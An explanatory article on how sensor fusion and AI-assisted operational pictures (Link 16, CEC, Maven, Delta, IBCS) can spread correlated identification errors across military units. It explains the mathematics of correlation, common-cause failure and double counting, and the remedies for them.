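# Correlated errors when many military systems rely on one AI-fused operational picture

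## How many sensors become one shared operational picture

An operational picture is a shared display, and the data behind it, that shows the position, identity and movement of forces and other objects. Ships, aircraft, air-defence batteries and headquarters use it at the same time. It draws on radars, drone cameras, satellites, receivers that pick up radio emissions, and soldiers who enter what they have seen. Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. Computers have done part of this work for decades, and over roughly the past ten years armed forces have added AI that detects objects, suggests what they are and summarises the result.

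The basic arrangement predates modern computers. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) recounts how Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, described the Battle of Britain in 1940 as a victory of three connected grids: one of sensors, one for command and communications, and one of weapons. These grids let the British mass fighters against German bombers at the right place and time. Modern systems keep this layout but have far more sensors and users.

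A mistake in the shared picture can reach everyone who relies on it. Suppose two ships both display an aircraft as hostile. If they used separate evidence, their agreement makes the identification more credible, but one ship may just be displaying what the other sent. Errors are correlated when one system being wrong makes another more likely to be wrong. Their worst results include fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces. But units have also fired on friendly forces because they lacked a shared picture, so cutting the links between them wouldn't obviously solve the problem. Where an error starts and how far it spreads depend on how the systems build the picture.

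### One aircraft, from echo to symbol

For example, an aircraft might approach a group of warships with a missile battery on the coast behind them. A ship's radar sends out pulses, and its receiver compares the returning energy with a threshold. If the threshold is too low, waves, rain and birds produce false detections, and if it is too high, the radar misses real aircraft. A detection gives the object's range and bearing, and on some radars its height and closing speed, each with some measurement error, but it doesn't identify the object.

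Tracking turns successive detections into a track, the running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960. From the last known position and velocity, the software predicts where the aircraft should be at the next sweep of the radar, and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In one dimension:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

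P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 300 metres and the radar has one of 100 metres, K = P / (P + R) = 90,000 / 100,000 = 0.9. The estimate moves nine-tenths of the way from the prediction to the measurement, and its standard deviation falls to about 95 metres. The calculation is valid only if the two errors are independent, which is a reasonable assumption for one radar but much less reasonable when the "measurement" is another unit's finished track.

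The software must also decide which detections or tracks belong to the same object, a step called track association. It draws a gate around the object's predicted position, sized according to the uncertainty, and accepts detections that fall inside. This is easy in an empty sky but hard when two aircraft cross or when two radars are aligned to slightly different norths. The same problem arises between units. If a ship and a battery hold tracks a kilometre apart, a person or a program has to judge whether there is one aircraft or two. Merging two real aircraft into one track can pass the identity of one to the other. Splitting one aircraft into two tracks creates a phantom, which may well lack the original's friendly label.

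The next step is combat identification, which means deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The quickest evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an interrogator sends a coded radio challenge and a friendly transponder answers it. A valid answer in Mode 4, the older encrypted military form, shows little more than that the aircraft holds the right key. Mode 5, which replaced it in US and NATO forces from about 2020, has stronger encryption and gives each platform its own number. A second level of Mode 5 adds a position report.

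A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence of anything, because the transponder may be off or broken, its key may have expired, the aircraft's own wing may block the antenna, or the interrogator may be at fault. Civilian airliners carry no military mode. An aircraft that doesn't reply therefore remains unknown, and operators have to consider whether it is following an agreed corridor, how fast and how high it flies, what its radar emits, and whether anyone has seen it. Much of this evidence is suggestive at best, and a damaged friendly aircraft hurrying home can look much like an attacker.

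The two main US naval networks distribute sensor data differently. Link 16 is the encrypted radio network on which US and allied forces exchange tracks and identities. Each participant transmits in time slots allotted by planners, and a track message gives a number, position, course, speed, identity and a rating of the track's quality. To avoid duplicates, only the unit with the best data on an object reports it, so most participants see one unit's conclusion. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares the radar measurements themselves. The US Navy has it on its Aegis warships, carriers and E-2D radar aircraft, and Australia also uses it. Every member runs the same processing on the same measurements and gets the same track, which is precise enough for a ship to fire at something its own radar cannot detect. CEC can average out one radar's random error, which Link 16 cannot do, but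 a fault in the common processing would show up on every ship at once.

Finally, an officer aboard one of the ships or in the battery decides whether to fire. The officer has perhaps a minute to decide, using the symbol and the rules of engagement. The symbol shows little of the doubt from the earlier steps, so a confident identification and a marginal one can look the same on the screen.

### Where AI enters

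Nearly everything described so far can run without AI as the term is now used. Kalman filters, gates and identification tables are equations and rules that engineers write down and can test one by one. A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples. Rules fail on cases their authors did not foresee, but it is harder to list in advance the inputs that will make a learned model fail, which tend to be those unlike its training data. Many fielded air-defence and naval systems consist mostly of written equations and rules. The headline of Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Eyes Quadrupling IBCS Production*, about a US Army air-defence network already in full-rate production, lists AI among the things the manufacturer still plans to add.

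Object recognition in imagery is the most established use of learned models. In Maven Smart System, the US forces' main AI-assisted picture, computer-vision models find potential targets in satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around them, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ukraine's equivalent is Delta. James Andreasen, a US Army pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes how it works in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. A model named Avengers inspects drone video in the background and flags probable vehicles. A person reviews each cue, classifies the object only as far as the evidence supports ("car", "howitzer", "unknown"), and publishes it to a map layer with coordinates, time, imagery and the reporting user's handle. Ukraine's defence ministry credits Avengers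 with finding 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, in about 2.2 seconds each. That figure does not measure how often the model flags something harmless, which matters more for mistaken attacks.

Models can also classify tracks, for example by using speed and flutter to sort small radar returns into drones and birds, and they can flag anomalies such as a ship that leaves its usual route. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, expects machines in such systems to do a growing share of the work of sorting data, detecting anomalies and correlating signals, while people concentrate on what the result means. He points out that an operator can in principle check whether an object is an enemy vehicle, and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong, but there is no such check on a prediction of enemy intent at the moment of decision.

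Language models are furthest from the sensors. CSIS reports that in Maven they answer questions in ordinary language, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections, while a separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike. CSIS also describes a demonstration by Palantir, the company that builds Maven, in which Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and passed them to a language-model agent. A false detection at the start of such a chain could end up as a fluent sentence in a briefing, several steps removed from the original image.

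### The systems in use in late 2026

Link 16 and CEC still carry tracks and measurements between units. The newer systems build a wider picture on top of these links or alongside them.

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects air-defence radars and launchers that once worked only in fixed sets. The Army's *Army integrated air and missile defense system achieves full rate production* describes it as a common network for all the service's air-defence echelons. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, promises "a single integrated air picture" from any sensor, according to Shephard's *Integrated Battle Command System gets production go-ahead for US Army*. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* reports that Polish forces use IBCS and US forces are introducing it.

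Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's attempt to do something similar for everything else on land. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with unified data and many applications on top (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Two divisions spent most of a year testing parallel versions, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 the Army settled on one data layer for both, with software from Anduril, Palantir and Raft (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align common data baseline*). Soldiers at a desert exercise in July liked the real-time location tracking but complained of overheating hardware, dropped connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). By October the Army was delivering the software to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific,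 and had hired nine companies to write applications for it (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

Maven has the widest reach of these. All US combatant commands use it, and the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, during the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). NATO has its own version, which reached full technical operational capability on 22 June and is cleared for the alliance's classified network (Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational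 Capability*, 2026). Poland signed a contract on 27 November for a system to cover every command and branch of its forces (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026).

An August 2025 order made Delta the Ukrainian military's only operational data exchange tool, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025). Soldiers use it through a browser or phone. Its developers plan to share the source code and ongoing updates with partner countries. Allison (2026) reported in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system* that the first should get Delta in 2027. Germany signed a letter of intent in November to be the first foreign user, on terms that exclude access to Ukraine's combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s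 DELTA* (2026).

### What sharing corrects and what it spreads

Units that share one picture can correct each other's isolated errors, but they also share the errors that remain. Andreasen describes the older American way of passing a target along, in which a drone crew reads out a grid reference by voice, a staff section types it into one system, and an artillery cell types it into another. Each retyping can introduce a new mistake, but it also gives someone a chance to notice an old one. A single live record removes the retyping. In Delta each later user, in the words of the Modern War Institute article, "inherits the work already completed", including any mistake in the first classification, unless somebody checks the evidence behind the symbol. Delta makes checking fairly easy because it keeps each object's provenance, the record of which sensors, models and people the data came from,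 and when. Andreasen, who wants the US Army to adopt Delta, still lists stale tracks, duplicate reports and conflicting classifications among the failures that units should train for.

Combining sensors can correct some errors. A ship whose interrogator has failed can learn from another ship that an aircraft did answer, and IBCS can keep passing fire-control data when individual sensors stop working. But a sensor that goes silent is much easier to deal with than one that keeps sending wrong data. Having many sources also doesn't guarantee that a second one can check the first. US Central Command's Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count cited by CSIS, but any particular building or vehicle may appear in only one of them.

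Shared errors have three kinds of cause, the simplest of which is shared data. A misaligned radar or a mislabelled vehicle misleads everyone who receives the report, whatever software they use.

Shared software or models can produce the same error from different data. If two units use the same recognition model and it mistakes farm vehicles for missile launchers, both will see a launcher marked on the screen, even though their drones are looking at different vehicles. Germany's arrangement for Delta separates this cause from the previous one, since Germany would share Ukraine's code but not its operational data. Poland's Maven is similar. The program is Palantir's, but the Polish forces alone hold the keys, servers and information, as Adamowski reports. A false report in one country's system would then stay there, but a flaw in the common code could appear in both. The US military had a similar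 dependence because Maven's language functions ran on the models of one company, Anthropic. After the military and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over terms of use, a senior Pentagon official promised never again to be "single-threaded with any one model". He was worried about supply, but using several models could also help catch errors. The Joint Warfare Centre notes that NATO's version can run models from several companies, though this would catch mistakes only if staff put the same question to more than one model.

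Shared procedures are the least visible cause of correlated errors, because armies generally consider them a strength. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a common display does not amount to common understanding, and that joint forces need shared definitions and agreed assumptions before AI speeds up their decisions. He is surely right about coordination, but if an agreed assumption is wrong, every crew that relies on it can make the same mistake. For example, two crews with separate radars and separate software might both be trained to treat an aircraft as hostile if it is outside the corridor, gives no IFF reply and is descending towards them. Both would then classify a friendly pilot as hostile if he took the shortest way home with a dead transponder and a damaged engine. A third radar would not help him, because the first two had measured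 his position correctly.

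## What correlation does to the chance of error

Average accuracy does not show how much damage shared errors can do. Suppose twenty air-defence units must each identify every aircraft that comes near, and each unit is wrong 1 percent of the time. That makes 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong identifications per aircraft on average, whether the units work separately or all copy one picture. But copying concentrates the errors on fewer aircraft. If the units err independently, exactly one unit is wrong for about 16.5 percent of aircraft, two or more are wrong for about 1.7 percent, and all twenty are practically never wrong together. If they copy one picture, all twenty misidentify the same 1 percent of aircraft.

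*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated answers from language models, contains a short proof that also applies here. If n sources have the same accuracy and a correlation of r between any two of them, the expected number of errors does not depend on r, but its variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. For twenty perfect copies, r = 1, so the variance is twenty times as large. A trial that records only how often each unit errs would not show this increase.

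Armed forces share pictures because they expect better accuracy, so suppose that combining the sensors cuts the error rate from 1 to 0.3 percent. For 1,000 aircraft, the expected results are:

| Arrangement | Wrong identifications, all units | Aircraft that at least one unit gets wrong | Aircraft that all twenty get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pictures, 1% error | 200 | 182 | practically 0 |
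| One shared picture, 1% error | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| One shared picture, 0.3% error | 60 | 3 | 3 |

The better shared picture produces less than a third as many errors, but every one of them is common to all twenty units.

### When bunched errors do more harm

The shared picture is much safer for a friendly pilot flying home alone past all twenty units. With separate pictures, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one unit mistakes him for an enemy. With the better shared picture, the chance is 0.3 percent. An error in the shared picture might lead all twenty units to fire instead of one, but this matters little because one missile may be enough to shoot him down. Even a shared picture no more accurate than the separate ones would cut his risk of being misidentified from 18 percent to 1 percent.

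Bunched errors do more harm when damage grows faster than the number of mistaken units. For example, a friendly warship that can stop at most four incoming missiles will be hit if five or more units misidentify it and each fires one. If the units' errors are independent, this happens roughly once in 700,000 encounters. With the better shared picture, it happens three times in 1,000.

Bunching also weakens cross-checks. If a battery may fire only after one particular neighbour has confirmed the target, and the two err independently, both are wrong about one aircraft in 10,000. If the neighbour reads the same picture, its confirmation adds nothing and the figure stays at three in 1,000. However, if any two of the twenty separate units are enough to confirm a target, at least two will be wrong about the same aircraft 1.7 percent of the time, and the shared picture again has the lower error rate.

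Escalation is harder to quantify. A government can explain one stray missile as an accident, but twenty launches within a minute look deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a June 2025 CSIS report on the errors of military AI, Kuntz considers a network that would identify targets and allocate weapons across a whole theatre of war. Kuntz argues that both sides could feel pushed to fire early in a crisis that neither wanted to become a war, because waiting would give mobile targets time to hide and the enemy time to strike first. That argument is about speed, but a false report of an attack would be especially dangerous if it reached every headquarters while they were under that pressure.

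On the other hand, a shared error may be easier to catch. Suppose each crew has a one-in-ten chance of noticing, from its own camera or a radio call, that a label is wrong. If only one crew has the wrong label, it will miss the error nine times in ten. If twenty crews have the same wrong label, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, and a single correction can then fix every display. This works only if the crews have some evidence from outside the shared picture, enough time, and a way to send the correction back. The calculation also assumes that crews notice errors independently, which is doubtful if they have the same training. Crews with separate pictures can also catch errors by comparing displays, because if two conflict, at least one is wrong.

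### How many independent sources there really are

Most real sources are neither independent nor perfect copies. A common measure for the cases in between is the effective number of independent sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the sources' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Ten sources with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent ones. If ten radars each measure an aircraft's range with a standard deviation of 100 metres, averaging them reduces this to 32 metres when their errors are independent, but only to 61 metres when r = 0.3. Adding more radars barely helps because, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out for majority votes among agents, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already found, in *Limits for the Precision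 and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources carry as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

Some recent measurements come from language models, which are easy to test in large numbers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, made from five openly available models with two kinds of prompt each, pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026),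 five models that sorted software packages were worth about 1.6 independent models. These values don't carry over to air defence, because none of the models was identifying aircraft, but they make it unsafe to assume that models are independent just because different companies built them.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and it is a poor guide to rare joint errors. If two sources are each wrong with probability q, then:

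chance that both are wrong = q² + r × q(1 − q)

With q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the two sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, but the probability that both are wrong is 0.00109, about eleven times the figure for independent sources. For the same r, this ratio grows as errors become rarer.

The effective number also does not determine how often a majority will be wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* works through a case in which all the agents copy one common signal with probability r and otherwise decide independently. If five units are each wrong 10 percent of the time and decide independently, a majority is wrong in about 0.9 percent of cases. If they all copy a common signal 30 percent of the time, this rises to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.9, or about 3.6 percent, and adding units cannot bring it below 3 percent. A different pattern of dependence with the same r would give a different error rate.

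Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when their judges' errors were concentrated in a small group, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strong models from different companies was still slightly more accurate than that of the mixed group.

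### Shared failures in reliability engineering

Engineers who design backup pumps and generators have long had to deal with common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, splits a component's failure probability q into an independent part, (1 − β)q, and a part βq from causes that disable the whole group at once. For two channels:

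chance that both fail ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, meaning 10 percent of failures are shared, the probability that both channels fail together is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.00108. For independent channels it would be 0.0001. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the 0.00108, so adding a third channel only lowers it to 0.00100. Keeping two channels and halving the shared fraction to 5 percent would lower it to 0.00059.

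*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) reports that the beta factor (β) is still the default model for common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Typical values are 1 to 10 percent for well-designed backup equipment, and higher where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. These figures come from industrial equipment, and identification errors may behave quite differently. But two batteries that take an aircraft's identity from the same message share nearly all the errors in that message, so their β for identification must be close to 1.

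A shared failure needs both a cause and what *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) calls a coupling factor, the condition that lets one cause affect several components. In an operational picture, a misaligned radar might be the cause, and the network that distributes its tracks might be the coupling factor. Components with different designs can still be coupled. The NRC handbook mentions a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* extends the beta factor to the software of reactor control systems, estimating it from qualitative features of the design, so the result depends on a good deal of expert judgement even though it looks like a measured number.

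The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes that either one component fails or all of them do. NRC notes that US reactor operators have mostly replaced it with models that give separate probabilities to two, three or more failures, though it remains useful when data are scarce. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of thirty components, all set so that any two components had 20 percent of their failures in common. The average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.24 to 6.0. In the model with the lowest average, components nearly always fail alone, but about one failure event in 120 takes out all thirty. In the model with the highest, around six usually fail at once and all thirty practically never do. Tests on pairs of components therefore could not show whether losing all thirty at once was a realistic risk.

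### Models of networks that sense and shoot

So far this section has assigned values to r and β. A model of how errors spread would have to derive them from who sends what to whom, and public work on this for weapons is scattered. Some of it comes from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where students simulated munitions that search an area on their own, classify what they find and attack it. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes*, found that letting munitions cooperate in attacks helped when their warheads were weak, but could not make up for a higher rate of attacks on false targets. This is to be expected, since sending more weapons after a wrong report does not correct the report.

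Dunkel's *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Search Munitions* compared munitions that did not cooperate, munitions that cooperated only in attacks, and munitions that also cooperated in classifying objects. When false-target attacks were rare, cooperative classification caused the munitions to miss some real targets. It did better as false-target attacks became more common, because it made their rate lower and steadier. Gozaydin's *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2003) found a similar trade-off, with cooperating munitions attacking significantly fewer false targets but also killing significantly fewer real ones.

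Such a cross-check is much less useful if both munitions carry the same recognition software. In later work on drone searches, King, Jacques and colleagues (2020) describe sensors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a sensor reports one kind of object as another. Capturing shared errors would take a joint table of how often both sensors report the same truck as a launcher, because a separate table for each sensor shows only how often that sensor errs.

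*Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) models how errors build up down a chain of command. Each level passes on the errors it received and corrupts a fraction of the messages that were still correct. If that fraction is 5 percent, 14 percent of initially correct orders are wrong after three levels. The fraction depends on how many messages a level has to handle, and in the simulations, instability in one part of the hierarchy tended to spread. The model is meant to illustrate a mechanism, and it leaves out subordinates who spot a bad order and query it, so errors can only accumulate.

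Errors can build up in a similar way when one algorithm feeds another. Kuntz expects the errors of combined algorithms to generally vary independently and often cancel, but warns that they can all fall in the same direction. Four independent errors of 5 metres typically add up to about 10 metres, while four in the same direction add up to 20. In an example from the report, experienced soldiers label objects as suspicious after searching the villages with the most guerrillas. Algorithms trained on those labels overestimate the danger in a quieter village, and another algorithm uses their results to plan the soldiers' route. Assuming independence seems optimistic for algorithms that share training data. Kuntz saw no indication in 2025 that the Pentagon had department-wide measures of accuracy that could inform such decisions.

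Public models that combine correlated identification errors, a shared picture and several shooters are hard to find. A commentary in Small Wars Journal asserts that an AI misclassification will spread across sensor networks and command chains before a human has time to stop it. But a correction can travel over the same links just as fast. If a crew needs forty seconds to notice the error, the correction comes too late when the batteries fire after thirty seconds, but it can stop all of them when they wait a minute.

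## When one report is counted several times

A network's estimates can become overconfident even when every sensor works correctly. If one report reaches a ship by several routes, and the ship's software treats each arrival as separate evidence, the stated uncertainty shrinks although nobody has measured anything new. Engineers call this double counting, data incest or rumour propagation.

### How copies produce false precision

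Suppose a coastal listening station works out an aircraft's position from its radio emissions. Along one axis the error has a standard deviation of 2 kilometres, and therefore a variance of 4 square kilometres. A ship has its own estimate, also with a variance of 4. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and the inverse variances add:

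1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

fused position = P × (x₁/P₁ + x₂/P₂)

Here 1/P = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2 and the standard deviation falls to 1.4 kilometres. This is a real gain in accuracy, because the two errors are unrelated and partly cancel.

Now suppose the ship has detected nothing itself. It receives the station's report directly, and again from a patrol aircraft that relayed it. The formula still gives a variance of 2. If the report arrives a third time, 1/P = 1/2 + 1/4 and the calculated variance falls to 1.33. But the average of three copies is the original number, and its true variance is still 4.

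The position on the screen hasn't moved, so the mistake may do no harm until a better sensor finds the aircraft. The tracker sizes its gate by the stated uncertainty, so the gate is now too small. With a gate of three standard deviations either way and a radar error of 100 metres, the tracker rejects about 0.3 percent of genuine detections if it uses the correct variance of 4. It rejects 8 percent if it has counted three copies of the report, and about a third if it has counted ten. Each rejected detection can start a second track for an aircraft that already has one. The tracker also gives too little weight to the detections it accepts. For a new measurement with a variance of 4, the correct gain is 0.5, but triple counting reduces it to 0.25, so the track moves only half as far as it should.

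Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated double counting with road vehicles. A truck and a car tracked a van as it approached a junction, then exchanged and fused their tracks as they went. Fusion that ignored the shared information worked fairly well at first. As the double counting built up, the stated error became too small, new measurements had too little effect, and the track overshot when the van turned. This result comes from a single simulated run, though the researchers call it typical.

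Counting a report more than once distorts identification in much the same way. Suppose 10 percent of the aircraft in an area are hostile, and a report is four times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for any other (a likelihood ratio of 4). Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Counting the same report twice gives 16 to 9, or 64 percent, and counting it three times gives 64 to 9, or 88 percent. Repeated counting can also make a hostile aircraft seem harmless. If the chance that it is hostile starts at 50 percent, one report with a ratio of 1/4 correctly lowers it to 20 percent, but counting that report three times lowers it to 1.5 percent.

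Military identification software does this kind of multiplication. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller) describes the standard process. The software turns each source's declaration, such as "no IFF reply", into a list of how likely that declaration would be for each kind of object. It multiplies the lists together, applies a prior based on the expected mix of forces, and proposes the identity with the lowest expected loss. The multiplication is correct only if the sources err independently. The software also checks for contradictions between sources and can alert the operator, but this check can't detect repeated reports, because copies of one report always agree. NATO has recognised the problem. The 2009 edition of its standard for combining identification data, *STANAG 4162*, since superseded, has a chapter called "Fusion options regarding dependencies".

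### Where hidden dependence comes from

The most obvious cause is a network with more than one path between two units. In *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, Noack, Sijs and colleagues describe a unit A that sends its data to B and C, which each combine it with their own data and send the result to D. Suppose A, B and C each have an independent measurement with a variance of 4. B and C then each send D an estimate with a variance of 2. If D treats these estimates as independent, it reports a variance of 1 for their average. But A's measurement is in both, so it makes up half of D's average, and the true variance is 1.5. Weighting the three measurements equally would have given 1.33. D's estimate is therefore slightly worse than it could have been, and its stated variance is much too low. D cannot detect the overlap from the two messages, because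 B and C sent only their finished estimates.

Loops in the network worsen this repeated counting, because an estimate can return to the unit that sent it and circulate again. Clark and Campbell warn in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters* that fused estimates in such networks may become overconfident and corrupt the system.

Two trackers can also make correlated errors without exchanging messages. A Kalman filter's prediction allows for some unpredictable motion, called process noise. If both trackers predict straight flight and the pilot turns, both predictions will be wrong in the same direction. Noack and colleagues show that if two errors are independent before the prediction, their covariance afterwards equals the variance of the process noise. For example, if each tracker's error has a variance of 1 and the process noise adds 0.5, each variance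 rises to 1.5 and the errors have a correlation of 0.33. Using separate radars doesn't prevent this, because the shared error comes from the aircraft's manoeuvre.

*The Effect of the Common Process Noise on the Two-Sensor Fused-Track Covariance* (Bar-Shalom and Campo, 1986) calculates the size of this effect for a common type of tracking filter. Over a wide range of process noise, fusing two sensors' tracks shrinks the area of uncertainty to about 70 percent of what one sensor gives. A calculation that ignores the dependence between the tracks would put it at 50 percent, so the true area is 40 percent larger than the stated one. The effect depends on how predictably the target moves. *On BMD Target Tracking* (2014), which deals with missile defence, calls the correlation negligible for objects that follow the laws of orbital motion, because their paths are so predictable. A fighter pilot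 under attack flies much less predictably, so the correlation matters more.

Shared prior data are a third cause. If two units start their tracks from the same cue, their errors are fully correlated at first, and only new measurements reduce that correlation. When units combine identity estimates, a shared prior can unexpectedly make the result too low. Suppose a ship and a battery start from the same 10 percent prior and each receives an independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each arrives at 31 percent. Combining both reports correctly gives 64 percent, but software that multiplies the two final probabilities and rescales them gets about 16 percent because it counts the low prior twice. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes this naive multiplication of received beliefs as a sure way to produce data incest.

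People can create a feedback loop that the network's designers avoided. A watch officer sees a hostile symbol and tells a neighbouring headquarters by voice that a hostile aircraft is approaching. Someone there enters this as a human report, which then appears to confirm the symbol it came from. The closest formal work is on online ratings, where reviewers see earlier ratings before adding their own. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* finds that the public rating can then differ substantially from a fair one. In simulations for *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), repeated information biased the agents' estimates, and an algorithm that removed the repeats brought them very close to the correct values. But the algorithm used an exact record of who had influenced whom, which no headquarters has for its voice traffic.

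Two receivers can also pick up the same false signal. Most large ships announce their name, position and type by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which Bodenmüller notes is easy to spoof. If a frigate and a satellite both receive the same false AIS message, the network gets two reports of it.

### Keeping account of what units share

The most direct remedy is to store the covariance between the two estimates, c, and put it into the calculation. For a single coordinate, the formulas of Bar-Shalom and Campo become:

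weight on the second estimate = (P₁ − c) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2c)

P = (P₁P₂ − c²) / (P₁ + P₂ − 2c)

In D's case, P₁ and P₂ are both 2. A's measurement contributes half of each estimate, so c = ½ × 4 × ½ = 1. The formula gives P = 3/2 = 1.5, the true variance. D's estimate is no better than before, but the error attached to it is now correct.

Tracking c requires extensive records because every prediction, measurement and exchange changes it. In a large network, each unit would need information about every step the others take. *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions* (Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck, 2021) presents a method in which each unit keeps its own record of the shared errors and sends that record with its estimate. The record grows steadily with time, so the method keeps recent steps exactly and replaces older ones with a conservative bound.

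In one test, two units observed the same moving object and took turns sending each other their estimates. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the error of naive fusion immediately grew out of control. The new method came closest to the optimal result when it kept five steps of measurement errors. With only two steps, it was no more accurate than covariance intersection, which needs no records. Keeping only a short record therefore loses much of the benefit, at least when units exchange data constantly. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes fusion with stored correlations as infeasible for trackers that blend several models of an aircraft's motion, because no closed formula exists.

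D could also subtract the duplicate, but only if it has A's original report. Inverse variances measure information, and B and C each supply 1/2. D subtracts the 1/4 from A that it would otherwise count twice. This leaves 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, or a variance of 1.33, the same as if D had received all three measurements separately. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) gives an example in which the last member of a small network removes all the repeats by subtracting the first member's estimate. Exact removal is impossible without the direct link between those two.

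A channel filter automates the subtraction. For each link, it estimates the information the units at its two ends already share and passes on only what is new. Julier explains in *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion* that this is exact only if the network is a tree, with a single path between any two units. Twenty units then need 19 links, whereas linking every pair would take 190. But a tree has no spare routes, so losing one link cuts it in two, and the channel filters have to be recalculated from scratch after any rearrangement. This is a serious drawback for forces that move, go silent and face jamming.

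Radtke and colleagues also tried a channel filter in a network that wasn't a tree, with 25 sensors that each received data from their three nearest neighbours. The filter was about as accurate as covariance intersection, and its stated uncertainty matched its actual errors. The sensors exchanged data only every fifth step, which gave each one time to collect new measurements. Where units exchange data constantly, the filter's approximation would probably be worse.

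Forces can avoid most of these difficulties by sharing raw measurements instead of finished tracks, as CEC does. Every unit then processes each measurement once. Julier notes that engineers use this approach, but that it needs a lot of bandwidth and assumes that every link always works. He says that for a network of arbitrary shape, no scheme that relies only on exchanges between neighbours can both be optimal and estimate its own errors accurately.

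Provenance tags are less demanding. Each measurement gets a unique label, and each fused estimate carries the labels of everything that went into it. D would see A's label in both messages and know that they overlap. If all the labelled measurements go to one central computer, as Noack and colleagues describe, it can discard repeats. Units that fuse data locally can use the labels to detect a duplicate, but not to remove it. Removal gets harder with time because each prediction blends the shared information with process noise. Forsling and colleagues point out that the shared information then no longer separates cleanly from the rest.

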